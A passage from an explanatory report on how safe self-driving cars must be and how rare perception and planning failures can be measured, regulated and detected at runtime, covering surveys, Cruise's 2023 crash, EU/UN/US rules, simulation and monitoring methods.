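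The wording of the 76% question matters because most people can't be safer than three quarters of drivers, although most can be safer than the average if a few terrible drivers cause a large share of crashes.

The third study is the most informative because it was an experiment. The researchers told about half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, and those participants lowered their own ranking from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly. So people who think highly of their own driving do demand safer cars, but their self-regard may not be the cause. The link could also come partly from the survey's design, because people answered both questions one after the other on similar sliding scales.

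The experiment weakens Slotkin's explanation for the slow adoption of self-driving cars and suggests that convincing people they drive worse than they think would do little to make them accept robotaxis.

### What people do when a service arrives

Shariff and colleagues warn that people were answering about a hypothetical future and might behave differently in a real one. They mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax soon after getting into a self-driving car and sometimes come to trust it too much.

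Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe on that measure. That is about what survey respondents asked for, so Waymo's popularity doesn't show that people drop their demands once they can hail a robotaxi.

Tesla's robotaxis are a better test. People have ridden in them without a safety monitor on board, although the cars had driven too few miles to show whether they were safer than human drivers. At least some passengers evidently don't wait for proof, but they may be unusual. In one of Shariff and colleagues' surveys, 19 of the 449 people asked about self-driving cars would have ridden in one that ranked among the country's least safe drivers.

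People who ride in a robotaxi choose to accept its risk, but pedestrians and other drivers are exposed to it without having a choice. Passenger demand therefore doesn't show whether everyone at risk finds the car safe enough. This is a reason for a regulator to set the maximum failure rate instead of leaving it to customers.

### Errors that no attentive driver would make

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 made an error that no attentive driver would make. A human-driven car had hit the woman and thrown her into the robotaxi's path, and the robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, so it drove on with the woman trapped underneath.

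An attentive human might not have avoided the initial impact, but almost any driver would have known they had just hit a person and stayed where they were. Cruise's car misinterpreted what had happened and acted on that error, so the dragging counts as a hallucination in the sense used here. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they responded after a collision.

Cruise's early public statements described the human driver's role but left out the dragging. California cited misrepresentation as well as safety when it suspended the company's permits on October 24. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis soon afterwards.

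Cruise's conduct makes it hard to tell from this case whether the public would forgive an error a human driver wouldn't make. If the company had described the dragging on the first day, the state might have settled for a recall and a temporary limit on the fleet. Still, one severe and bizarre failure, badly disclosed, mattered more to regulators than any average crash rate Cruise could have offered.

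Psychologists have found that people react especially badly when something meant to protect them harms them, a reaction they call betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working. The other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants were willing to choose the first, even though it roughly doubled their overall risk. Self-driving cars may provoke the same reaction, particularly when their makers advertise them as lifesavers.

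Slotkin sees a similar double standard in the response to a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, and none crashed. But some stopped and waited for remote staff who were too busy to answer, and a city official called for a hearing. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day without making the news. (At the 2025 rate it is about 100.)

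His complaint is only partly fair. Cars that stop together in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance, which is especially dangerous during a blackout. A strange error also deserves more concern than an ordinary one, because other people on the road rely on predicting what a car will do, and because the error may come from a flaw that the whole fleet shares.

But as with Koopman's school crossings, banning cars that made such errors would lead to more deaths if the cars killed far fewer people overall than human drivers do. The sensible response is to require companies to report and fix such errors quickly, and to judge the total number of deaths separately.

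### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase closely resembles the British legal test for careless driving, which is driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single incident, but it is much harder to turn into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent people drive or how often they crash.

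The new United Nations rules have almost the same wording. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, the cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and their software may not change itself by learning as it drives. The restriction on learning shouldn't affect Tesla or Wayve much, since they retrain their models centrally and send out updates.

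The rules come in two versions, and the binding one, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, countries in the relevant treaty have six months, until the end of January 2027, to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The other version is for countries outside the treaty, such as the United States and Canada, which have to write it into their own law before it applies.

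The European Union comes closest to giving a number. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death every 10 million hours. At an average of 30 mph, that is:

10,000,000 hours × 30 mph = 300 million miles per death

This is about 3.3 times as safe as US drivers were in 2025. The result depends heavily on the assumed speed. A robotaxi that averages 15 mph in city traffic would cover only 150 million miles in the same time, so under a per-hour limit, slower vehicles can cause more deaths per mile.

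The Commission calls the figure "indicative" and derives it from accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it demonstrates that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in a comparable service, so matching human drivers would be enough. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to take account of how competent, careful drivers perform, so it contains at least two standards of different strictness.

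The table converts several possible standards to US conditions. The last column shows how many people would die each year if every vehicle in the country met the standard and Americans drove as far as they did in 2025.

| Standard | Miles per death | US deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers in 2025 | 91 million | 36,640 |
| US drivers in 2024, without alcohol-related deaths | 120 million | about 27,600 |
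| EU indicative figure, at 30 mph | 300 million | about 11,100 |
| Four to five times as safe as US drivers | 360–450 million | about 7,300–9,200 |

The European figure is close to what respondents in the Chinese and Korean surveys asked for. Even this strict standard would allow about 30 deaths a day in the United States.

The EU regulation also sets requirements for particular situations, which may matter more for hallucinations. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses its path in plain view. If the pedestrian is hidden, the vehicle only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. Failing to detect a visible pedestrian therefore counts as a failure, however safe the vehicle is on average. The regulation also requires manufacturers to address the hazards of false and missed detections, even when no part of the vehicle is faulty.

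US federal law sets no comparable number. California requires a declaration of safety but lets the company choose both the threshold and the human driver used for comparison.

### From deaths to model errors

Engineers can use a death rate only after converting it into an error rate. Mobileye proposes that regulators define what counts as a failure and then set an acceptable mean time between failures, starting at roughly the human level. It treats perception and driving decisions separately. Engineers can count perception errors because the presence of a car ahead, for example, is a matter of fact. For decisions that require judgement, such as whether to give way at a junction, Mobileye wants regulators to define reasonable risk by formal rules.

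This division suits Mobileye's design but is much harder to apply to an end-to-end model that outputs only a path. For such a model, a regulator would have to count dangerous paths, whatever their cause.

The definition of failure matters as much as the number of hours. Mobileye defines a perception failure as an error that inevitably leads to a crash. If its target of 10 million hours uses that definition, it requires about a thousand times as long between crashes as human-driven vehicles average. Those vehicles are in a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles, or roughly every 10,000 hours at 30 mph. If a failure meant a death, the same target would only match the EU's indicative figure.

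Some hallucinations are also far more dangerous than others. Suppose one in ten failures to detect a stopped truck on a motorway kills somebody. To stay within one death per 300 million miles, a driverless car could make that error at most once every 30 million miles, even if it never killed anyone in any other way. Phantom braking could be tolerated far more often, since NHTSA found no collisions among the thousands of Tesla complaints. A single limit on hallucinations per mile would therefore be too strict for phantom braking or far too loose for missed trucks.

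A supervised car can make more errors, because the driver should catch most of them. If drivers caught 99 out of 100 missed trucks, the model could miss one every 300,000 miles and still meet the same standard. But somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would face a missed truck about once in 25 years. It's hard to believe drivers would be ready 99 times out of 100, given how soon people's brain activity fell in Cummings's simulator.

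## Whether rare failures can be measured before deployment

The failures that matter most are so rare that a test fleet will probably never have one, and a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a car has a fatal failure with probability r in each mile, independently of every other mile. Its chance of getting through n miles without one is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

Statisticians usually rule out any value of r that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound:

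e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

A car with no failures in a million miles could therefore still have a true rate of about three per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this rule to the US traffic death rate, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

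At the 2025 rate of 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles, and Waymo had driven 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. But the rule only works for a record without deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and somebody in another car died. If a death like that counts, the fleet has to drive much further:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on expected deaths | Miles needed to match US drivers in 2025 |
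|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 705 million |

Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes is the fairer measure for a single fleet, and it shortens these distances by about a third. But it includes every fatal crash involving one of the fleet's cars, whoever caused it.

Either way, Waymo could drive this far only by putting its cars into service. No company could have collected the same evidence beforehand.

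### Why the miles don't simply add up

The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every mile, but Waymo's total covers many versions. If the current version has driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles alone give an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 14 times the human rate. To include the older miles, engineers have to assume that the updates made nothing worse. That assumption is often reasonable, but it would have been wrong for Waymo's school bus update.

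New cities raise a similar problem. Millions of miles of driving in Phoenix provide good evidence that a car brakes for stopped traffic, but almost none about how it handles snow.

Failures also come in clusters, as when seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on one day in May. If one flaw can affect a whole fleet at once, the fleet may have a clean record only because it has not yet encountered the situation that triggers the flaw. The uncertainty is then larger than the value calculated from the formula.

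For a known hazard, engineers can count encounters instead of miles. To show that a car fails to stop for fewer than 1 in 10,000 loading school buses, they need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A test track could supply some of these, but the encounters have to vary, since 30,000 passes of the same parked bus in sunshine would provide little more evidence than one.

### Getting more evidence from each mile

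Engineers can also count events more common than deaths. Measuring a rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 events. At human drivers' rates, cars would have to travel about 9 billion miles to record 100 deaths, but only about 110 million miles to record 100 vehicles in injury crashes.

Deaths are hard to estimate from injury crashes. About 58 of the 1,024 injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark (5.7%) would be serious, compared with about 3 of 183 (1.6%) for Waymo's own cars. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, making the cars look too dangerous. The same ratio would make a car look too safe if it drove gently in city traffic but occasionally failed to detect a stopped truck on a motorway.

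Near misses are more common still. One measure of them is time to collision, the distance between a car and an obstacle, such as another vehicle, divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres away and closing at 15 metres per second has two seconds left. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey by Song, Hu and colleagues, says that safety estimates built on such measures are easy to compute and interpret but work poorly in busy city traffic, where road users negotiate with one another and block one another from view.

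Near-miss counts also leave out some relevant errors. If a robotaxi passes a loading school bus when no child is crossing, its time to collision never drops, because nothing is in its path. Phantom braking on an empty road doesn't produce a near miss either.

Another approach is to make dangerous scenes happen more often in a simulator and correct for this afterwards. Suppose other drivers cut in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one of every 50 such cases. Its true rate is one crash per 5 million miles, so it would take 500 million miles of ordinary driving to produce 100 crashes. If the simulator produces a cut-in every 100 miles, a thousand times as often as on the road, the same 100 crashes take only 500,000 miles. Engineers then count each as a thousandth of a crash:

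(100 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 500,000 miles = 1 crash per 5 million miles

This method, called importance sampling, gives the right answer only if the engineers know how common the scene is on real roads. If cut-ins are ten times as common as they think, the true rate of cut-in crashes is ten times their estimate. The estimate also leaves out crashes in scenes that nobody has put in the simulator.

Real traffic is also harder to reweight than this example. Each nearby driver makes many small decisions, and the weight for a whole drive is the product of the weights for every decision the simulator altered. With many vehicles, these products vary so much that a few drives can dominate the result.

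Feng and colleagues addressed this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature in 2023. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make a dangerous move only when it was likely to matter. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and give a learning program almost no useful signal, so the team removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. At those rates, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

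The gain is large, but it applies only to crashes that other drivers' movements can provoke. Feng and colleagues also tested real cars on tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. These tests mainly measure how the software reacts to other vehicles, and would do little to reveal that it sometimes misses a white truck in its camera images or mistakes a shadow for an obstacle.

Some tools look for perception failures directly. *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (Snyder, 2026) describes one from GM, SHIFT3D, which gradually changes the shape and pose of an object such as a sedan until the perception software has trouble detecting it. According to GM, retraining on these objects reduced near-miss collisions by more than 30%. SHIFT3D is therefore a good way to find objects the software misses before anyone is hurt. But nobody knows how often real vehicles resemble GM's distorted sedans, so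 the results can't be converted into failures per mile.

### Closed-loop simulation and Waymo's Critic

These methods are only as good as the simulators they use. Waymo considers replaying recorded drives insufficient, so it also tests its software in closed-loop simulation.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a tool for simulating rare driving situations. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want, moving the other road users, or giving the car a different path. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road, which would be hard to stage in real life.

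People could not watch all of Waymo's real and simulated driving, so the company built another AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving. It examines the millions of miles Waymo's cars drive each week and tens of billions more in simulation. It flags problems from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. Waymo says that without a good critic, its driving software would risk "grading its own homework".

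Waymo's Critic has one clear advantage over the driving model, because a recording shows what happened next. If the car hit something where it had detected nothing, the recording makes the error obvious. But Waymo makes both systems, and they could miss the same errors if they learned from similar data. Waymo describes what the Critic looks for but doesn't say what share of bad driving it misses.

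Waymo's recalls show that a car can do well in simulation and still have serious flaws. Its cars drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through closed freeway lanes despite extensive simulated driving. Simulation may well have caught many other failures before they reached the road.

Simulated distance is a poor measure of how thorough a test was. GM has a simplified simulator called Boxworld that covers 1,000 km for every second of computing time on a graphics chip. A single chip could therefore cover 272 million miles, or 438 million km, in about five days:

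438,000,000 km ÷ 1,000 km per second = 438,000 seconds

GM's Boxworld simulator includes little besides positions, speeds and the rules of the road. It has no shadows or reflections to misinterpret, so a model could drive in it indefinitely without having a perceptual hallucination. GM uses Boxworld to teach models tactics, such as when to merge, and a slower simulator to test them with realistic sensor data.

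### When the simulator invents a safe outcome

Realistic simulators can hallucinate too. A world model learns mostly from recordings of people driving safely, which contain very few collisions or cars leaving the road. *ReSim*, by Yang, Chitta and colleagues, found that earlier world models therefore tended to generate safe outcomes even for dangerous actions. In one example, they gave Vista, one of these models, a path that led off the road, and the car in the generated video didn't follow it.

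One of the worst errors a simulator can make in testing is to show a driving model staying in its lane when the model has steered toward a barrier, because the test then records a failure as a success.

ReSim addressed this by adding dangerous driving from the CARLA simulator. Two programs, one that drove well and one that chose its steering and speed at random, produced 88,000 clips of about five seconds each. ReSim combined these with 4 million clips of ordinary driving video and 85,000 clips of real driving that included the car's path.

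The ReSim paper also tested how closely generated videos followed real paths from 540 Waymo recordings. Vista had an average error of 1.89. ReSim's was 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, so the clips helped even with ordinary driving. Real video had an error of 0.58 because the measurement method isn't exact.

There were no real recordings of the dangerous paths to compare with, so ReSim's designers asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the path better. ReSim won by a large margin. But viewers can judge only whether a crash looks plausible, not whether the car would really have crashed or how badly, and ReSim learned about crashes mostly from CARLA's simplified physics.

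A simulator can also err by leaving something out, like the stop sign missing from Tesla's replay.

### Checking simulators against real crashes

The natural way to check a simulator is to see whether it reproduces real crashes. Waymo has published a study close to this. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

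These are good results, but human errors caused all 72 crashes. A simulation that begins with a drunk or speeding driver is unlikely to trigger a false prediction like the one that made Cruise's robotaxi hit the back of a bus. The study also largely assumed the simulator was accurate, since nobody could repeat the crashes on a real road to see whether Waymo's car would have avoided them.

Crashes involving automated cars would make a harder test. Song and colleagues list several, including two from China in 2025. In March, a Xiaomi SU7 using highway assistance crashed fatally into barriers at roadworks, and in August a Baidu robotaxi in Chongqing drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit. A developer could rebuild such a scene in a simulator, run the software version that was in the car, and see whether the car crashes again. If it doesn't, the simulator has probably left out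 whatever caused the failure.

Companies may measure rare failures privately, and Tesla does replay old ones, but the published evidence is thin. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers are moving toward closed-loop testing but still lack enough traceable evidence to validate it. They also found that existing datasets contain too few rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions.

A company could check its simulator more convincingly by publishing the crash rate it predicts for a new software version, releasing the software, and comparing the prediction with the actual crash rate over the following year. No developer appears to do this. Waymo is best placed to try, because it already publishes its crashes and mileage.

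### What a safety case asks about a learned driver

Regulators increasingly ask for a safety case that combines test miles and simulation, because neither is enough alone. The developer starts with a broad claim, for example that the car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix, and divides it into narrower ones, such as that the car yields to pedestrians at night. The developer then supports each narrower claim with evidence from track tests, simulation or the road. A reviewer can challenge a particular claim or the evidence for it.

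UL 4600, a standard written mainly by Koopman, lists what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It sets no maximum failure rate. Under the standard, the safety case should address whether the training and test data for learned parts properly represent the conditions the car will meet. The developer should also choose measurements that would reveal, after release, that a claim in the safety case was false.

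ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to hallucination because it covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken. Developers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazardous ones, including those not yet discovered. This organises the work sensibly but leaves open how a developer would know that few undiscovered hazards remain, which is the long-tail problem again.

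The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. According to *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), it requires safety analysis in every phase of development and emphasises data quality, robustness and uncertainty estimates. All five researchers work at NVIDIA, which has an interest in getting large driving models approved, yet they find that existing standards lack specific provisions for such models.

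Two standard methods of fault analysis don't suit a driving model built as a single network. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods assume that parts either work or fail, and that engineers can trace an effect to its cause. In a large network, millions of parameters contribute to every output, and an error may be a slight shift in many of them, so a traditional fault tree would show the whole network as one box.

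Pitale and colleagues instead divide the network into blocks, such as the part that compresses camera images and the part that plans the path, and match the traditional categories of failure to AI errors. A phantom pedestrian, for instance, becomes an "incorrect value". They then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores:

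| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mispredicted motion of other road users in bad weather | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
| Phantom objects caused by storing numbers less precisely to save computing power | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 |
| Other phantom objects | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 |
| Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 |

The exercise helps designers decide where to add protection. For example, it can show that a phantom object alone could cause an unsafe manoeuvre, so the design needs another check at that point.

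But the scores come from expert judgement, so the occurrence column depends on experts guessing how often a rare failure happens, which is the quantity to be measured. Multiplying the scores also hides differences between failures, because a failure with severity 3 that is very hard to detect (3 × 6 × 9) gets the same 162 as a phantom pedestrian. Dividing the network into blocks may also mislead, since end-to-end training adjusts all the blocks together and an error may not come from any single one.

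The new United Nations rules make the safety case central. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that it contained general requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no numerical ones.

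A June amendment to the rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, addresses simulation errors by requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations. For a world model, an accurate list of limitations would have to cover whether it can show a crash.

### Approval before sale and self-certification

A safety case is more useful if somebody independent reads it before the cars are on the road. In Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

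In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised), which Tesla calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel while they supervise the car, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Approval for the whole European Union depends on a vote by member states, which could be held on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A: EU approval of Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

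The Dutch review gave an outside body some control. In November, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a lower cap on how far the software can exceed the speed limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the margin had been 50%, which would allow 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. It is odd that a system with this margin was on European roads. A speed cap is written down and easier to check than a rare failure to detect a truck, so if approval didn't prevent such a large speed margin, it may well miss rare detection failures.

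Outsiders have little chance of finding out how thorough the review was. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000. RDW denies that Tesla gave it misleading data. Tesla's pressure doesn't prove that RDW gave way, but because the file is sealed, the public has to rely on RDW's own account of the review.

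US rules allowed Tesla to carry paying passengers in the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, before anyone outside the company had checked its certification. Tesla began the service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some federal standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

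One of the federal safety standards requires a foot control for the brakes. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. Tesla replied by the October 30 deadline, but the public version is one sentence stating that the entire file is confidential business information. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had taken the slower route of petitioning NHTSA and got approval in July.

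The inquiry could force Tesla to change the Cybercab or apply for an exemption, but it won't reveal much about hallucination. It concerns standards for brakes, mirrors and other equipment, and a Cybercab could meet those standards and still drive into a stopped truck. NHTSA's notice doesn't mention the driving model.

In the past year, NHTSA has begun rewriting eight of the equipment rules, covering items such as brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). These changes would make it easier to certify a car without a driver's seat, but they don't add a test of how the car drives. The United States voted for the UN rules in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but Sidley had judged in March that the country would almost certainly not write them into its own regulations.

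Tesla hopes to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). The number of cars could then grow much faster than the evidence about their safety.

European-style approval seems better than self-certification, because it at least makes a company defend its evidence to someone who can refuse. But no authority can measure a one-in-100-million-mile failure from a file. What it could do is limit how quickly a fleet grows. After n miles without a death, the upper bound of 3/n implies that the next n miles would cause, on average, no more than about three:

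3/n × n = 3

A regulator could therefore let a fleet double its total distance, check the record, and then let it double again. Three deaths is far too many to accept from a small trial, so the early stages would have to limit serious injuries or missed vehicles instead, and keep a human on board. A major software update would also have to send the fleet back at least one stage, which companies used to updating their cars whenever they like would probably resist.

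## Whether a car can tell that its model is wrong

Testing will not find every rare failure before release, so it would help if a car could detect failures as they happen. A runtime monitor is software that checks the driving model on the road and raises an alarm when the model seems to be wrong. Hallucinations are especially hard for it to detect because the model produces them with high confidence.

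### Low confidence and disagreement

The simplest monitor uses the model's confidence. Many driving models assign a probability to each possible path, so the car can raise an alarm when the chosen path scores below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation, but a model that has learned a wrong rule may apply it with full confidence. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) examined 50 simulated scenes in which a single model had crashed. The model's confidence four seconds before the crash gave no useful warning.

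Disagreement among several models worked better. Developers train several copies of a model, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and on different random samples of the data. On the road, every copy scores the same proposed path, and the monitor measures how far the scores spread:

uncertainty of a path = variance of the copies' scores

The copies of the model in an ensemble give similar scores in familiar scenes because they have learned much the same thing, but their scores can differ in unfamiliar scenes, where training didn't force them to agree. Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes by their own ensemble and found that this variance was a useful warning sign.

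They also used the disagreement to choose a path. Suppose three copies rate one path 9, 9 and 1, and another path 6, 6 and 6. The first path has the higher average, but a cautious planner compares the lowest ratings and chooses the second. Filos and colleagues trained their models in one simulated town and tested them on road layouts it didn't have. The table shows how many drives succeeded.

| Unfamiliar layout | Drives | Single model | Ensemble, average rating | Ensemble, lowest rating |
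|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

The ensemble helped everywhere but still failed on most roundabouts, so a car can detect that a scene is unfamiliar and still have no good path through it.

Ensembles are also poor at catching errors that every copy shares. All the copies are likely to learn the copycat habit of repeating the last action, because it matches human recordings so well. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a monitor gives a dangerous plan a higher risk score than a safe one, where guessing would score 50%. A simple check for whether the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path scored 79% for the planner UniAD and 72% for VAD. When five copies of each planner voted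 using this check, the scores were 82% and 70%, so the extra copies added little.

### Why unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to measure how far a scene is from the training data. A driving network converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features. Engineers run the training data through the network, record the features, and fit a statistical description of which combinations are common. On the road, a monitor calculates how improbable the current features are and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

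Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether distance in a driving model's features can identify failures, using 5,119 moments of recorded driving. They counted a plan from the model VAD as a failure if it was more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or hit a road user that the human's path avoided. Distance in the front-camera features ranked failures above successes 50% of the time, no better than chance, and distance in the bird's-eye-view features did so 53% of the time. The method reached up to 73% on a different network that draws lane maps.

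The result was probably poor because strangeness and danger are different things. A carnival float on the other side of the road is strange but harmless. Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses every day before one of the cars hit a bus, so a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar scenes might well not have flagged it.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can reliably learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. Roughly, this is because the same familiar examples are compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar ones. A boundary that works for one kind will be wrong for another, and the training data doesn't show which kind the car will meet. If some dangerous scenes look exactly like safe ones to the cameras, no boundary can separate them.

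Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri found in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Even then, a developer may not know whether it has collected enough. A car could still detect an overturned trailer, but every detector relies on assumptions about what strange scenes look like, and those assumptions can be wrong.

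### Comparing sensors and asking a language model

A car can also check its model by comparing sensors, even in familiar scenes. It builds one list of obstacles from its cameras and another from radar or lidar, aligns the two in space and time, and raises an alarm if something in its path appears on only one list. This is the most direct check for false and missed objects. For example, radar gets no reflection from a shadow that the cameras mistake for an obstacle, but it does get one from a white truck that they miss against a bright sky. However, radar also picks up harmless metal, such as overhead signs, and heavy snow can degrade several sensors together. The comparison can't catch a false prediction about an object that every sensor has detected, and it isn't possible in a car with only cameras.

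Some scenes are odd only in their meaning, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) started from real Tesla failures of this sort. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a language model then checks the description for anything that could mislead the car. In simulated driving, this method caught different anomalies than two conventional detectors did, so it complemented them. It was less useful with a robot arm controlled by a purely learned policy, because such policies often fail for no reason a person could identify. This seriously limits the method for end-to-end driving, since the language model may correctly find nothing odd in a scene where the driving network is about to fail.

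Language models are also slow, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) paired one with a fast detector. When the detector raises an alarm, the robot switches to a recovery plan while the language model evaluates whether the anomaly matters. In one test run, the language model classified the anomaly as harmless, and the robot returned to normal operation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that the language model needs information about the particular car's weaknesses, because a car tuned for crowded streets fails differently from one tuned for country roads.

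If the driving model writes out its reasons for a path, a language model can also check whether the path matches them. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this on 100 outputs from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The best monitor used Claude Opus 5.5 and described the path relative to the lane, so that following a bend didn't look like a turn. It flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. An alarm based on the distance to other road users flagged 4 unsafe paths and 33 safe ones.

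But people had already removed another 50 outputs whose written reasons were unreliable, usually because they cited something the scene didn't support. Those 50 contained 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. A car would have to catch these too, without anyone sorting the reasons first.

### Predicting a planner's next failure

The most promising recent monitors learn directly from a planner's failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three planners in the CARLA simulator and recorded every collision, route deviation, and missed red light or stop sign. They then trained a small program to predict, from the planner's internal features, whether one of these failures would occur within 2 seconds. The program gives a risk score to each element the planner represents, such as another vehicle,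 a lane or the car's own plan, and combines the scores so that a single high-risk element can dominate the overall score.

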